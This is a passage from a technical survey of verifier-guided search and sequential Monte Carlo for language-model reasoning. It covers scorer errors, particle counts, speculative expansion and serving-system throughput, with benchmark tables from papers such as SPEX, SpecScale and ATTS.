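| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

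The PRM helped all three generators. Perplexity made no difference to Qwen and seems to have hurt the other two, although the standard errors at k = 4 reached 3.4 points. The choice of scorer matters, but the experiment doesn't test the formula. The paper never measures D or s, and accuracy with the PRM was highest at the widest beam, so no turning point appeared.

The formula is also weaker than it looks because it doesn't account for how often a random pick would be right. With D/s = 1 and 16 candidates, far above the limit of 2.6, the correct candidate still gets the highest score 26 percent of the time, while a random pick finds it only 6 percent of the time. The paper notes that its limit is cautious. Beam search keeps several candidates, so one wrong candidate with a higher score isn't enough to remove the correct one, and real pools often contain more than one correct candidate. Search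 should therefore help up to the limit, but this doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that a wider search makes results worse.

If instead a fixed share of the candidates is correct, with the same independent noise, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct, so larger pools keep helping. Independent noise can't explain why Llama did worse with a search than without one. A more likely explanation is that perplexity slightly favours some wrong steps, such as fluent statements of a common mistake, which would make D negative.

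It is also doubtful that the scorer's errors are independent. The paper argues that they are, because the system samples and scores each candidate separately. But candidates with the same parent share most of their text, and the same scorer rates them all, so a flaw that wrongly raises one score will probably raise the others.

The paper suggests two ways to check whether a scorer can support a wider search. The first is to measure the gap between the top two scores. When Mistral answered biology questions with perplexity as the scorer, this gap was below 0.1 in 44 percent of 2,770 selections, and in one of those a wrong step beat the correct one by 0.009. But a small gap can also mean that both candidates are good. The second, more direct check is to compare k = 2 with k = 1 on a small set of questions with known answers.

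### When independent answers overtake the search

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied the kind of large-budget losses Snell and colleagues reported. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators for GSM8K and for MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They used two scorers, a value model trained to predict whether a prefix would lead to a right answer and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels.

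The search kept b prefixes at each pause and wrote eight extensions of each, so it ended with b finished answers. Yu and colleagues compared the search with b independent answers on coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer.

With b = 1, the search was far ahead. On GSM8K, the PRM gave it a lead of more than 20 points, but independent answers overtook it by b = 16 and led by about 5 points at b = 32. On MATH, independent answers overtook the search with the value model at b = 4 and led by about 20 points at b = 32. These are the differences in coverage for DeepSeekMath on MATH, where a positive number means that the search was better:

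| Scorer | Finished answers | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

At b = 32, the search lost most on the harder problems, where it should be most useful. It lost even more when the training data excluded the level being tested. With the value model, the deficit on level 5 grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

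Measuring coverage puts a search at a disadvantage because its surviving answers often share much of their text and so tend to succeed or fail together, while 32 independent answers are separate attempts. Coverage is the right measure when a program, such as a proof checker, can identify a correct answer. A system that has to pick one answer with an imperfect scorer may not be able to use the extra coverage. However, the comparison favours the search in another way, because the search generated about eight times as much text for the same number of finished answers.

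To find the cause of the failures, Yu and colleagues completed each candidate prefix 16 times on MATH and 4 times on GSM8K. They called a prefix valid if any completion was correct. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches with the value model, the search at some point had valid candidates but kept none of them. In the rest, the generator at some point produced no valid candidates.

These percentages may exaggerate the scorer's part in the failures. If a prefix has a true value of only 0.05, 16 completions will include a right one 56 percent of the time, so some of the valid prefixes were unpromising. But generating more candidates didn't solve the problem. As the number of candidates at the first pause increased to 256, the share of problems with a valid candidate kept rising, while the share in which the scorer's top choices included one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

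### How small errors build up

A scorer that is almost right about every prefix can still lead a long text far from the intended distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a generator that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c, and 0 otherwise. A prefix without a c therefore has an exact value of (2/3)^m when there are m letters left to write.

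Suppose the scorer overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10 percent and scores all others exactly. A system that draws each letter in proportion to the generator's probability times the score will write *a* with probability 1.1/2.1 = 0.524 instead of 0.5. The last column below gives the total variation distance between the actual and intended distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one set of answers under the two distributions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

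| Length of the answer | Intended number of a's | Actual number of a's | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

Every answer is still correct, since none contains a c. The error changes how often each correct answer appears, which matters only if the user wants correct answers in the generator's own proportions.

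The error builds up because the system applies the 10 percent bonus to a new choice at every letter. A particle filter that uses the ratio rule would divide the bonus out at the next pause, although resampling might have removed some candidates by then.

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that the error doesn't grow with length if each prefix's score equals its expected score one step later. The scorer in the example doesn't meet this condition. If a prefix ending in b has a score of 0.40, its expected score after the next letter is 0.42.

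A score can also arrive too late. In another of their examples, the generator writes 0 and 1 equally often, but 73 percent of the digits in the target distribution are 1. The scorer gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one digit shorter, so a new 0 and a new 1 get the same score, and the system keeps writing them equally often. The next score shows whether the last digit was a good choice, but a system that can't backtrack can't use it.

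Step-by-step sampling has neither problem when the values are exact. Beam search can still fail. In the earlier example with 20 binary digits, it discards the prefixes of the best answers because their average reward is low.

### Deleting the last step

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, can undo a choice. It generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling the solutions of counting problems. At each move, VGB either deletes the last step of the current prefix or adds a new one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

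```
delete the last step:   V(prefix)
add step z:             π(z | prefix) × V(prefix + z)
```

With exact values, the weights for all possible additions sum to V(prefix), which is also the weight for deletion, so VGB deletes a step in half of its moves. If a prefix has a true value of 0.3 but a score of 0.6, and its extensions have exact scores, the weight for deletion is 0.6 and the total weight for additions is 0.3, so VGB goes back two times out of three. The inflated score makes VGB enter the prefix too often but also back out of it more often.

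The two effects cancel exactly. If the final rewards are exact and the walk runs long enough, VGB samples finished answers with probability proportional to π × r, even if the scores for partial answers are wrong.

Scoring errors do affect how long the search takes. If every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the required number of moves is proportional to H² × (1 + ε)⁴, where H is the number of steps in an answer. Scores that are off by a factor of two can therefore require 16 times as many moves. Even with exact values, reaching a 100-step answer takes about 10,000 moves on average, because half of the moves go backwards. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the search at the first finished answer, which saves time but can bias the result.

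In the three-letter task with trained scorers, VGB stayed closer to the target distribution than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with length. In a task where useful feedback came late, it found a right answer sooner. Another experiment used a small language model trained to write sequences of 32 balanced brackets. With a similar number of calls to the generator, no setting of block-by-block best-of-N or rejection sampling beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

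The results with pretrained models were more modest. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of their lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, with an error of 70 instead of 92. The two methods did about equally well on the types of objects and the number of distinct tests.

A last experiment used no trained scorer and had the same model write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e". A prefix scored zero if it contained an "e" and α^m otherwise, where m is the number of tokens left and α is a constant below 1. For a wide range of α, an automatic judge rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those of a system that only blocked tokens with an "e". Rohatgi and colleagues say that most of VGB's benefits required extra computation. None of these tests used a PRM on mathematical problems.

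### How many particles a filter needs

VGB makes its moves one at a time, while a particle filter can extend all its particles at once. Golowich and colleagues prove how close the output of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) comes to the tilted distribution under two conditions. The first is that no single step multiplies the true value by more than C. If a prefix has value 0.2 and C = 2, no next step can raise the value above 0.4.

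The second condition limits the scorer's error. At every pause, the chi-squared divergence between the correct target and the one implied by the scores must be at most X. For scores S and true values V, this divergence is

E[S / V] × E[V / S] − 1

where both averages are over prefixes from the correct target. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the divergence unchanged, because only relative scores affect resampling. If the scorer overrates half of these prefixes by a factor of 2.4 and underrates the other half by the same factor, the divergence is about 1.

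For N particles and H steps, the total variation distance between the filter's output and the tilted distribution is then at most

√(H² × C × (X + 1) / N)

With H = 10, C = 2 and X = 1, keeping the error below 0.1 requires 100 × 2 × 2 / 0.01 = 40,000 particles. With 32 particles, the formula gives an error bound of 3.5, which guarantees nothing because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Real filters do much better than the bound. Golowich and colleagues report that the divergences in their text experiments were far larger than the number of particles, yet the filters still used the scores effectively.

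The two conditions predict which cases are harder. To measure them, Golowich and colleagues had Qwen3-0.6B write a story under one prompt and used SMC to imitate what it would write under another. They could calculate exact scores for this task, and with those scores SMC's error was larger when the two prompts produced less similar texts. When the prompts were identical and the scores were deliberately distorted, the error was larger with greater distortion.

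Even with exact values, SMC needs more particles for longer texts. Suppose the generator writes 0 and 1 equally often, and a 1 leads to twice the value of a 0. The target distribution is then 66.7 percent 1s, but SMC produces 58.3 percent with two particles, 62.7 with four and 66.2 with 32. It falls short because it can choose only among the digits it has sampled, and sometimes all of them are 0. This shortfall recurs at every step, so the number of particles has to grow at least in proportion to √H to keep the distribution accurate.

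Golowich and colleagues remove this problem with rejection sampling. Their variant picks a surviving particle at random, adds a step, and accepts the result with probability

V(new prefix) / (η × V(old prefix))

It repeats this until it has N accepted particles. The constant η must be at least as large as the biggest possible rise in the score from one step. In the example, with η = 4/3, the system accepts every 1 and half of the 0s, which gives exactly the right mix even with one particle. The error bound is now H × √(X/N), so the requirements for H = 10, C = 2 and an error of 0.1 are:

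| Scorer error X | Particles for standard SMC | Particles with rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 20,200 | 100 |
| 0 | 20,000 | 1 |

The variant is most useful when the scorer is nearly exact. It writes and scores about η candidate steps for each one it keeps.

Any filter that chooses its particles without using scores from later steps needs more particles as the number of steps, H, grows. Golowich and colleagues prove this for scorers that are always within a factor of about 20 of the true value. Once H is large enough, such a filter needs more than log H / (4 log log H) particles. This is hardly a restriction in practice, since the formula gives only 1.3 for a million steps. The result leaves open whether methods that look ahead or go back could avoid the growth.

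### Guarantees for beam search

In September 2026, *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* gave guarantees for a different kind of search, which ranks partial answers by the generator's own probabilities and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers. The search estimates these probabilities by sampling N next tokens from each prefix and counting them. The proof assumes a single best answer whose prefix is more probable, by a fixed margin, than every other prefix of the same length.

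A rare token that appears once in N samples seems to have probability 1/N, even if its true probability is far lower, and many such tokens can push the right one out of the beam. The paper constructs a case in which the generator gives each token of the best answer probability q, and ordinary beam search loses that answer at least half the time unless N is above 1/(16q²), which is 625 for q = 0.01.

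The remedy, confidence filtering, discards any token whose share of the samples is below a threshold slightly smaller than q. The number of samples that is enough then grows roughly in proportion to 1/q instead of 1/q². But the constants are large: with q = 0.01, ten tokens and a 10 percent chance of losing the best answer, the formula gives about 92,000 samples per prefix. The filter's advantage is therefore proved only for very small q, and the constructed case also needs a vocabulary of well over six million tokens. Since q is unknown in practice, a simpler version discards tokens that occur less than 0.3 times as often as the most frequent one.

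The guaranteed bound grows more slowly with answer length than the bounds for best-of-N. If the generator has a 0.8 probability of picking the right token at each step, it needs an average of 87 attempts to produce a fully correct 20-token answer and 70,000 to produce a 50-token one. In the paper's main tests, which use a simulated generator, best-of-N and voting quickly got worse as answers got longer, while beam search stayed accurate.

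The length still matters for the final choice. If the reward model has a mean squared error of 0.01, the part of the bound due to that error is already 1.9 at 20 tokens, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1.

The assumption about probable prefixes is also strong. The paper proves that without some such condition, a beam of one can lose the best answer at least three times in four, however many samples it takes. In the MR-BEN tests, ranking by perplexity didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the most probable reasoning often isn't the best. These guarantees therefore don't apply to PRM-guided search, where the scorer's errors affect every pause.

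### Does random selection cope better with errors?

Puri and colleagues argue that random selection depends less on the scorer than a search for the maximum does. Yu and colleagues tested this at single pauses by selecting candidates with a random draw from a softmax of the scores instead of keeping the top eight of 64. Selection succeeded if it kept at least one valid prefix when there was one. The table shows how many percentage points the random draw added to the success rate. The last two rows are for levels missing from the training data.

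| Problems | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.6 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| MATH | +2.8 | +5.4 | +6.1 |
| MATH level 4, unseen | +8.7 | +11.8 | +11.2 |
| MATH level 5, unseen | +5.3 | +10.3 | +11.2 |

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 makes the best candidate at most 1.1 times as likely as the worst, so selection is nearly random. It still kept a valid prefix more often than the scorer's ranking did. Random draws may also have helped by choosing more varied prefixes. But keeping one valid prefix among eight is an easy test. Yu and colleagues didn't run complete searches with random selection, so the effect on final answers is unknown.

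Golowich and colleagues compared 100 complete runs each of SMC and best-of-N on every MATH-500 problem, using 32 answers per run, a small Qwen2.5 generator and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. SMC was at least as accurate on the great majority of problems, so its higher average didn't come from large gains on a few. The pattern was similar on AIME 2024 and 2025. This is good evidence for scoring unfinished answers, but weaker evidence for random selection, because best-of-N doesn't select among unfinished answers at all and SMC, like best-of-N, returned its highest-scoring answer.

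Another experiment by Golowich and colleagues is evidence against the idea that SMC succeeds because it samples faithfully. On ten MATH-500 problems, they made the PRM's scores more or less extreme and measured the chi-squared divergence each time. Accuracy was often higher when the divergence was larger, the opposite of what the error bound would suggest. They measured the accuracy of a randomly chosen particle, so the final selection can't explain the result.

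The example with steps A and B from the beginning shows how this can happen. The generator writes A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, and their values are 0.25 and 0.75. With exact scores, a tilted draw followed by unguided writing gives a right answer 46 percent of the time. If the scorer underrates A tenfold, the divergence rises from 0 to about 2, but the system chooses B 88 percent of the time and is right 69 percent of the time, because the error favours the better step. Golowich and colleagues similarly suggest that more extreme scores remove wrong solutions more effectively but also remove some of the ways to reach a right one.

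For tasks with one right answer, random selection is mainly useful when the scorer may rank a good prefix below a bad one. If the ranking is reliable, stricter selection gives more right answers. Random selection also protects good prefixes less if the filter counts the same scores again at every pause. In Xu's example, if there are many particles, the weights are proportional to the scores and the scores don't change, the right solution's share would fall from 35 percent after the first pause to about 5 percent after the fifth.

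## Waiting at each step, and how systems avoid it

A beam search can't select the best candidates until the scorer has rated all of them. Candidates that finish a step early have to wait for the slowest one, the straggler, at a point engineers call a barrier.

### What the waiting costs

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reward Barrier*, illustrate the problem with three candidates that write 400, 200 and 150 tokens in one step. The system decodes them as a batch, adding one token to each unfinished candidate per round, so the step takes 400 rounds:

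| Rounds | Candidates still writing | Tokens written | Idle slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–150 | 3 | 450 | 0 |
| 151–200 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 201–400 | 1 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | | 750 | 450 |

Of the 1,200 token slots, 450 stand idle, or 37.5 percent.

The chip also works less efficiently as the batch shrinks, because fewer candidates share each read of the model's weights. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each has 14 gigabytes of weights. The chip reads all of them each round, which comes to 4.7 gigabytes per token with three candidates and 14 with one. Reading takes most of the time, so a round for one candidate lasts nearly as long as a round for three. In the example, the last 200 rounds take about half the time but produce only 27 percent of the tokens. The chip could therefore write extra text in the idle slots while adding almost no time, unless it is already busy with other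 requests.

*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, which presents a system called SpecScale, reports how long real searches spend waiting. Each search ran alone on the chip with 4 or 8 candidates, using Qwen2.5-3B as the generator and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) as the scorer. The median share of run time spent waiting was about 20 to 55 percent, and it rose as the problems got harder, from GSM8K to MATH to olympiad problems. On a busy server, other users' requests can fill the idle slots, but each user's search still has to wait for its slowest candidates.

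Stragglers are mainly a problem for systems that pause at paragraph breaks, not after fixed blocks of tokens.

Depth-first methods, such as Monte Carlo tree search, wait instead because they must finish one path and update the estimated values of its steps before choosing where to branch next. This avoids stragglers but leaves very little to run in parallel.

### Why selection needs every score

Standard resampling divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so one missing weight leaves every candidate's share unknown. Suppose the four candidates from the earlier examples would have weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, but the first is unfinished and has no weight yet. If weights can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the second candidate's share could be anywhere from 0.8/2.2 = 0.36 to 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. With four draws, it should get between 1.5 and 2.7 copies on average, and the system can't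 calculate the exact average until the first candidate has a weight.

*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) resamples only when the effective sample size is low. Checking this still requires waiting, because the effective sample size is calculated from the weights of all the partial completions.

*Parallel resampling in the particle filter* (Murray, Lee and Jacob, 2013) studied two resampling rules that don't need the sum of the weights. On a graphics processor, these were sometimes much faster than standard rules. For language models, though, the resampling arithmetic takes very little time compared with generating the text, and comparing two weights still requires waiting for both steps to finish.

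The system doesn't have to wait at each step if it can accept or reject each candidate independently of the others. In the rejection-sampling variant of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) described earlier, the chance of acceptance depends only on the candidate's old and new scores and a constant set in advance, so the system can decide as soon as it has scored the candidate.

### Starting the next step early

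Speculative expansion keeps the barrier but uses the waiting time. When a candidate finishes its step, the system starts generating that candidate's next step before knowing whether the search will select it. In the example with three candidates, the system could generate 250 tokens of the shortest candidate's next step before the slowest candidate finishes. It keeps those tokens if the search selects the shortest candidate and discards them otherwise.

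A head start helps only if it shortens the next wait. Suppose the shortest candidate's next step has 300 tokens and 250 of them already exist, so it needs only 50 more rounds. If the straggler also survives and its next step has 350 tokens, the search still waits 350 rounds.

SPEX, a system by Zhong and colleagues, predicts which candidates will survive by applying the search method's selection rule to those that have finished. REBASE's rule gives more extensions to higher-scoring candidates. If the last three of the four candidates above have finished, SPEX has three speculative branches to share among them. At the earlier temperature of 0.5, the softmax gives them 1.86, 0.68 and 0.46 branches, which round to 2, 1 and 0. Once the first candidate finishes with a score of 0.9, applying the rule to all four gives the second and third candidates one extension each. SPEX therefore keeps two of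 the three speculative branches and stops the other.

These predictions were less accurate deeper in the tree, where scores were closer together. In tests with REBASE, 40 to 60 percent of the speculative branches lay on the critical path, which determines how long the search takes. On average, SPEX generated only about 20 tokens in advance for each step on that path.

### Predicting a depth-first search

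Monte Carlo tree search usually chooses the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log N / n)

Here Q is the branch's average reward so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c controls how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. The averages change slowly, so Zhong and colleagues can predict the next few choices from the current ones.

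For example, suppose four branches have average rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 after one visit each, and c = 0.5. The search chooses the 0.8 branch. While the generator is still writing that path, SPEX adds a visit to the branch and recalculates. The 0.8 branch now scores 1.25 and the 0.7 branch scores 1.33, so SPEX starts writing from the 0.7 branch as well. This prediction is wrong only if the first path earns a reward above 0.97, because the search would then choose the 0.8 branch again. Even then, the speculative text may be useful, because the search can choose the 0.7 branch later.

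*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that continues without waiting for unfinished paths. It runs several paths at once and counts each as a visit before it finishes, so a branch with three finished paths and one in progress has four visits. This keeps the paths from all taking the same branch. In a test on 100 MATH-500 problems that required unusually long searches, running more paths at once reduced the average time and changed accuracy slightly.

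Their method also stops searches that are unlikely to reach a required score. It scores a path by the product of its step scores, which can't rise as steps are added, so a branch that has dropped to 0.25 can't reach a required score of 0.3. The search stops once every branch is below the required score. This rule alone ended only about 5 percent of searches, so the check also ignores branches with a poor first step. The full system reduced the time within which 99 percent of requests finish by a factor of up to 2.83, compared with running one path at a time.

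### Sharing the spare capacity

A server that handles several questions at once has to decide which of them gets the spare slots. SPEX first estimates how many branches the chip can run before arithmetic, instead of memory reading, becomes the limit. It then gives each question a score:

C × P × (size of the weights + size of the reusable KV cache)

C is the number of speculative branches the question could use, and P is the predicted share of them that will be useful. The sizes measure how much reading the branches can share with work already in progress.

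Suppose the weights take up 14 gigabytes and each of two questions has 2 gigabytes of reusable cache. The first question could use eight branches with P = 0.6, and the second could use four with P = 0.5. Their scores are 76.8 and 32. SPEX converts the scores to shares with a softmax. If it first multiplies the scores by 0.02, the shares are 71 and 29 percent. With eight slots, the questions get five and two branches after rounding down.

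SPEX also ends a search early if one answer is far enough ahead in the weighted vote. It requires a minimum number of finished answers and a lead of more than half the average score of the solutions that gave the second-placed answer. SPEX stops early because, in trees with a few very deep branches, most answers came from shallower branches, which were also right more often.

Across four generators, SPEX let depth-first search methods finish 1.8 to 3 times as many questions per minute, and purely breadth-first ones such as REBASE 1.2 to 1.9 times as many. (The paper's conclusion gives 1.7 as the highest breadth-first figure.) Depth-first methods gained more because they had little parallel work to begin with. The gains were smaller when the server handled more questions at once.

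Some of this speedup came from early termination rather than from using idle time. When Zhong and colleagues added the techniques one at a time, early termination alone gave a speedup of about 1.2×, which could account for the entire gain in the weakest breadth-first cases. The two newer generators used their own token probabilities as rewards, so the tests with them don't include the compute needed to run a PRM.

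### When speculation makes a server slower

The SpecScale paper tests plain speculation, which extends every candidate as soon as it finishes a step. This reduced the time per token when the server had few requests, but above about 8 concurrent requests it was slower than waiting. Elsewhere, the paper puts this crossover at 32.

Plain speculation is slower on a busy server because the slots it uses are no longer idle. With four candidates per request, an ordinary beam search averaged about three running at a time, while speculation averaged about six, many of which the search later dropped. Plain speculation also called the scorer two to three times as often, because it sent each candidate separately. These small batches used the chip poorly and repeatedly interrupted the generator.

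SpecScale uses three techniques to reduce this extra work.

**Early pruning** stops a candidate once k others have higher scores. Suppose the search keeps two of the four candidates, and all but the first have been scored, at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. SpecScale can stop the one with 0.1 immediately, but it has to keep the one with 0.3 until the first is scored. SpecScale also moves on to the next step as soon as k candidates have a perfect score of 1.0. This happens often because the PRM gave many steps exactly 1.0.

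**Shared computation** treats identical candidates as one. If four copies of a prefix need a next token, SpecScale runs the generator once and draws four tokens from the resulting probabilities. If three draws are "of" and one is "that", the next round needs two runs instead of four. At a temperature of 0.8, 25 to 50 percent of the generated tokens were common to several candidates. The technique also works without speculation.

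**Delayed scoring** collects steps in a queue so that the PRM can score many at once. SpecScale empties the queue when it reaches 2,048 tokens, because larger batches did little to improve the PRM's speed. It also empties the queue when all the candidates with the same parent have finished, or when one request's scoring has been postponed more than six times. In a test, the 2,048-token threshold raised throughput over immediate scoring by 9 percent with 4 candidates and 14 percent with 8. With a threshold of 4,096, candidates waited so long for their scores that throughput was lower than with immediate scoring.

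With all three techniques and eight candidates per request, SpecScale generated 1.51 times as many tokens per second on MATH-500 as a system that waits at each step with the 3B generator, and 1.43 times as many with a 7B one. With the 7B generator, its throughput was also 1.87 times that of FastTTS, a speculative system designed for a single user's computer (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge*).

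With Llama-3.2-3B, early pruning alone did not beat waiting. The paper attributes this to fewer perfect scores in the Llama tests. This suggests that much of the benefit of early pruning comes from moving on after k perfect scores.

### Which shortcuts can change the answer

Speculative expansion doesn't change the result of a beam search if the system discards the text of every candidate that the full selection rejects. Stopping a candidate that k others outrank is also safe, since the search keeps only k candidates. When runs share computation, the system draws tokens with the same probabilities as in separate runs. Delayed scoring doesn't change any candidate's score.

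Moving on after k perfect scores can change which candidates are selected, because a slower candidate that would also have scored 1.0 is never considered. The rule therefore favours candidates with short steps. Ending the search early, as SPEX does, can change the final vote. Suppose the leading answer has a total score of 2.1, and the second has 1.6 from two solutions that scored 0.8 each. The search can stop because the lead of 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.4, but one more solution with a score of 0.8 would have put the second answer ahead.

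The measured effect on accuracy is small. These are SpecScale's results with Qwen2.5-3B, as percentages of right answers:

| Problems | Candidates | Waiting | Early pruning | Plus shared computation | Plus delayed scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.1 |
| MATH-500 | 4 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| MATH-500 | 8 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 76.8 |
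| OlympiadBench | 4 | 27.2 | 27.5 | 28.6 | 27.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 8 | 30.4 | 29.4 | 30.7 | 31.5 |

Shared computation does not change the probabilities, yet adding it changed the OlympiadBench results by more than a point, so differences of this size are probably due to chance. There is no clear reason why early pruning should have raised accuracy on MATH-500 by three points.

For SPEX, the table shows REBASE with 16 answers per problem. BRUMO is a competition held by Brown University.

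| Problems | DeepSeek-R1-8B, waiting | DeepSeek-R1-8B, SPEX | Qwen3-30B, waiting | Qwen3-30B, SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| BRUMO | 73.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| HMMT | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 60.0 |

Zhong and colleagues suggest that early termination can improve accuracy by cutting off deep, unreliable branches before their answers are counted in the vote. But the largest difference in the table is two problems out of 30, so these results only rule out a large loss of accuracy.

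### Removing the barrier

A system that compares each candidate with a fixed threshold doesn't need to rank the candidates against one another. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ATTS*, use this approach to divide work between two models. A small model writes the candidates in blocks, and a large model scores each block by how probable it finds the text. The large model then takes over the candidates with the worst scores. To set the threshold, the system collects a sample of scores beforehand and calculates where each new candidate would rank among them:

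p = (number of sample scores no better than the candidate's + 1) / (number of sample scores + 1)

If 10 of 64 sample scores are no better than a candidate's, p is 11/65 = 0.17. With a threshold of 0.25, the large model takes over this candidate immediately, whatever the other candidates score. This threshold is meant to give the large model a quarter of the candidates. In three of four tests, the actual share was between 25.1 and 25.8 percent. In the fourth, with 16 candidates per question, it was 30.5 percent when the sample came from blocks of 500 tokens but the system then used blocks of 700.

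This table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter small model and QwQ-32B, with the same threshold for every question:

| Problems | Small model alone (% right) | ATTS (% right) | Large model alone (% right) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 83.0 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 1.76 |
| AMC 2023 | 74.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 1.01 |
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 4.03 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 2.04 |

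In their abstract, Xiong and colleagues claim no loss of accuracy, but in this table that is true only for AIME 2024. The AIME figures are all multiples of 6.7 points, which suggests that each set had only 15 problems. With a different 32B model, the speedup on MATH was 0.70, so ATTS was slower than the large model alone. Xiong and colleagues say this happens on easier problems when the small model reasons for longer than the large one. Their highest reported speedup, 56.7, is for 16 candidates with no limit on the number of rounds. These figures don't isolate the effect of removing the barrier, because a small model also generates much of the text.

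*ParaTempo* (2026) makes a separate decision about each branch when generating long reasoning traces. At regular intervals, it checks each branch's confidence in its current answer and either continues the branch, stops it for low confidence, or retires it because its answer has settled. When it stops a branch, it gives the free slot to a copy of a promising one. The confidence threshold depends on the current problem, and new copies are exempt until they have been through enough checks.

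*TreeThink* (2026) measures the speed and accuracy of an asynchronous tree search. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote proofs for the proof checker Isabelle on 32 mathematics problems, with four runs per setting:

| Branches at once | Problems solved (average) | Minutes per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1, synchronous | 18.50 | 3.72 |
| 2 | 17.75 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 17.00 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 17.75 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 16.25 | 0.46 |

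With 16 branches, the search was eight times faster but solved about two fewer problems. Much of the speedup must come from running branches in parallel, since the synchronous search ran only one. A synchronous search with 16 branches would be a better test of how much the barrier slows the search.

*Asynchronous Anytime Sequential Monte Carlo* (Paige, Wood and colleagues, 2014) introduced the particle cascade, a more exact replacement for the barrier in SMC. It divides each particle's weight by the average weight of the particles that have reached the same pause so far, including itself. If this ratio, R, is below 1, the particle survives with probability R and takes on the average weight. If R is 1 or more, the particle splits into R copies, rounded up or down, which share its weight. R is rounded down if earlier particles have already produced more copies than planned.

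Here is what happens if the four candidates arrive in the order 0.8, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3:

| Weight on arrival | Average so far | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | One copy with weight 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.22 | Survives with probability 0.22 and weight 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.50 | Two copies with weight 0.45 each |
| 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.57 | Survives with probability 0.57 and weight 0.525 |

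No particle waits for a later one. The order of arrival affects how many copies each particle gets, and the first to arrive always survives, however low its weight. But the weights compensate for this. The candidate with weight 0.1, for example, has an average weight of 0.22 × 0.45 = 0.1 after the draw, the same as before. Paige and colleagues prove that the filter's estimate of the normalising constant (the Z in the tilted distribution) is right on average, even if the order of arrival depends on the particles. This matters for language models because candidates with short steps would usually arrive first.

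The number of particles can grow too large, though. In one simulation, 100 particles became more than 15,000 by the eleventh pause when the particles arrived in the same order every time. With a random order, the number stayed close to 100. Paige and colleagues therefore choose at random which particle to run next and limit the total. When the total reaches the limit, the program stores several copies as a single particle with a multiplier.

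The cascade was tested on two simple statistical models, not text. It was about as accurate per particle as a standard filter and gave better estimates of the normalising constant in the same time. But with very few particles, the standard filter was faster, because the cascade starts many particles before any of them finish. The standard filter slowed down sharply only between 10,000 and 100,000 particles, far more than the 4 to 256 candidates in most language-model searches.

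## Memory, data movement and the full cost of scoring

Pausing to score candidates adds waiting time. The system also has to send new text to the scorer, keep the cached state of every surviving candidate, and run a second model that may be larger than the generator.

### What moves at a pause

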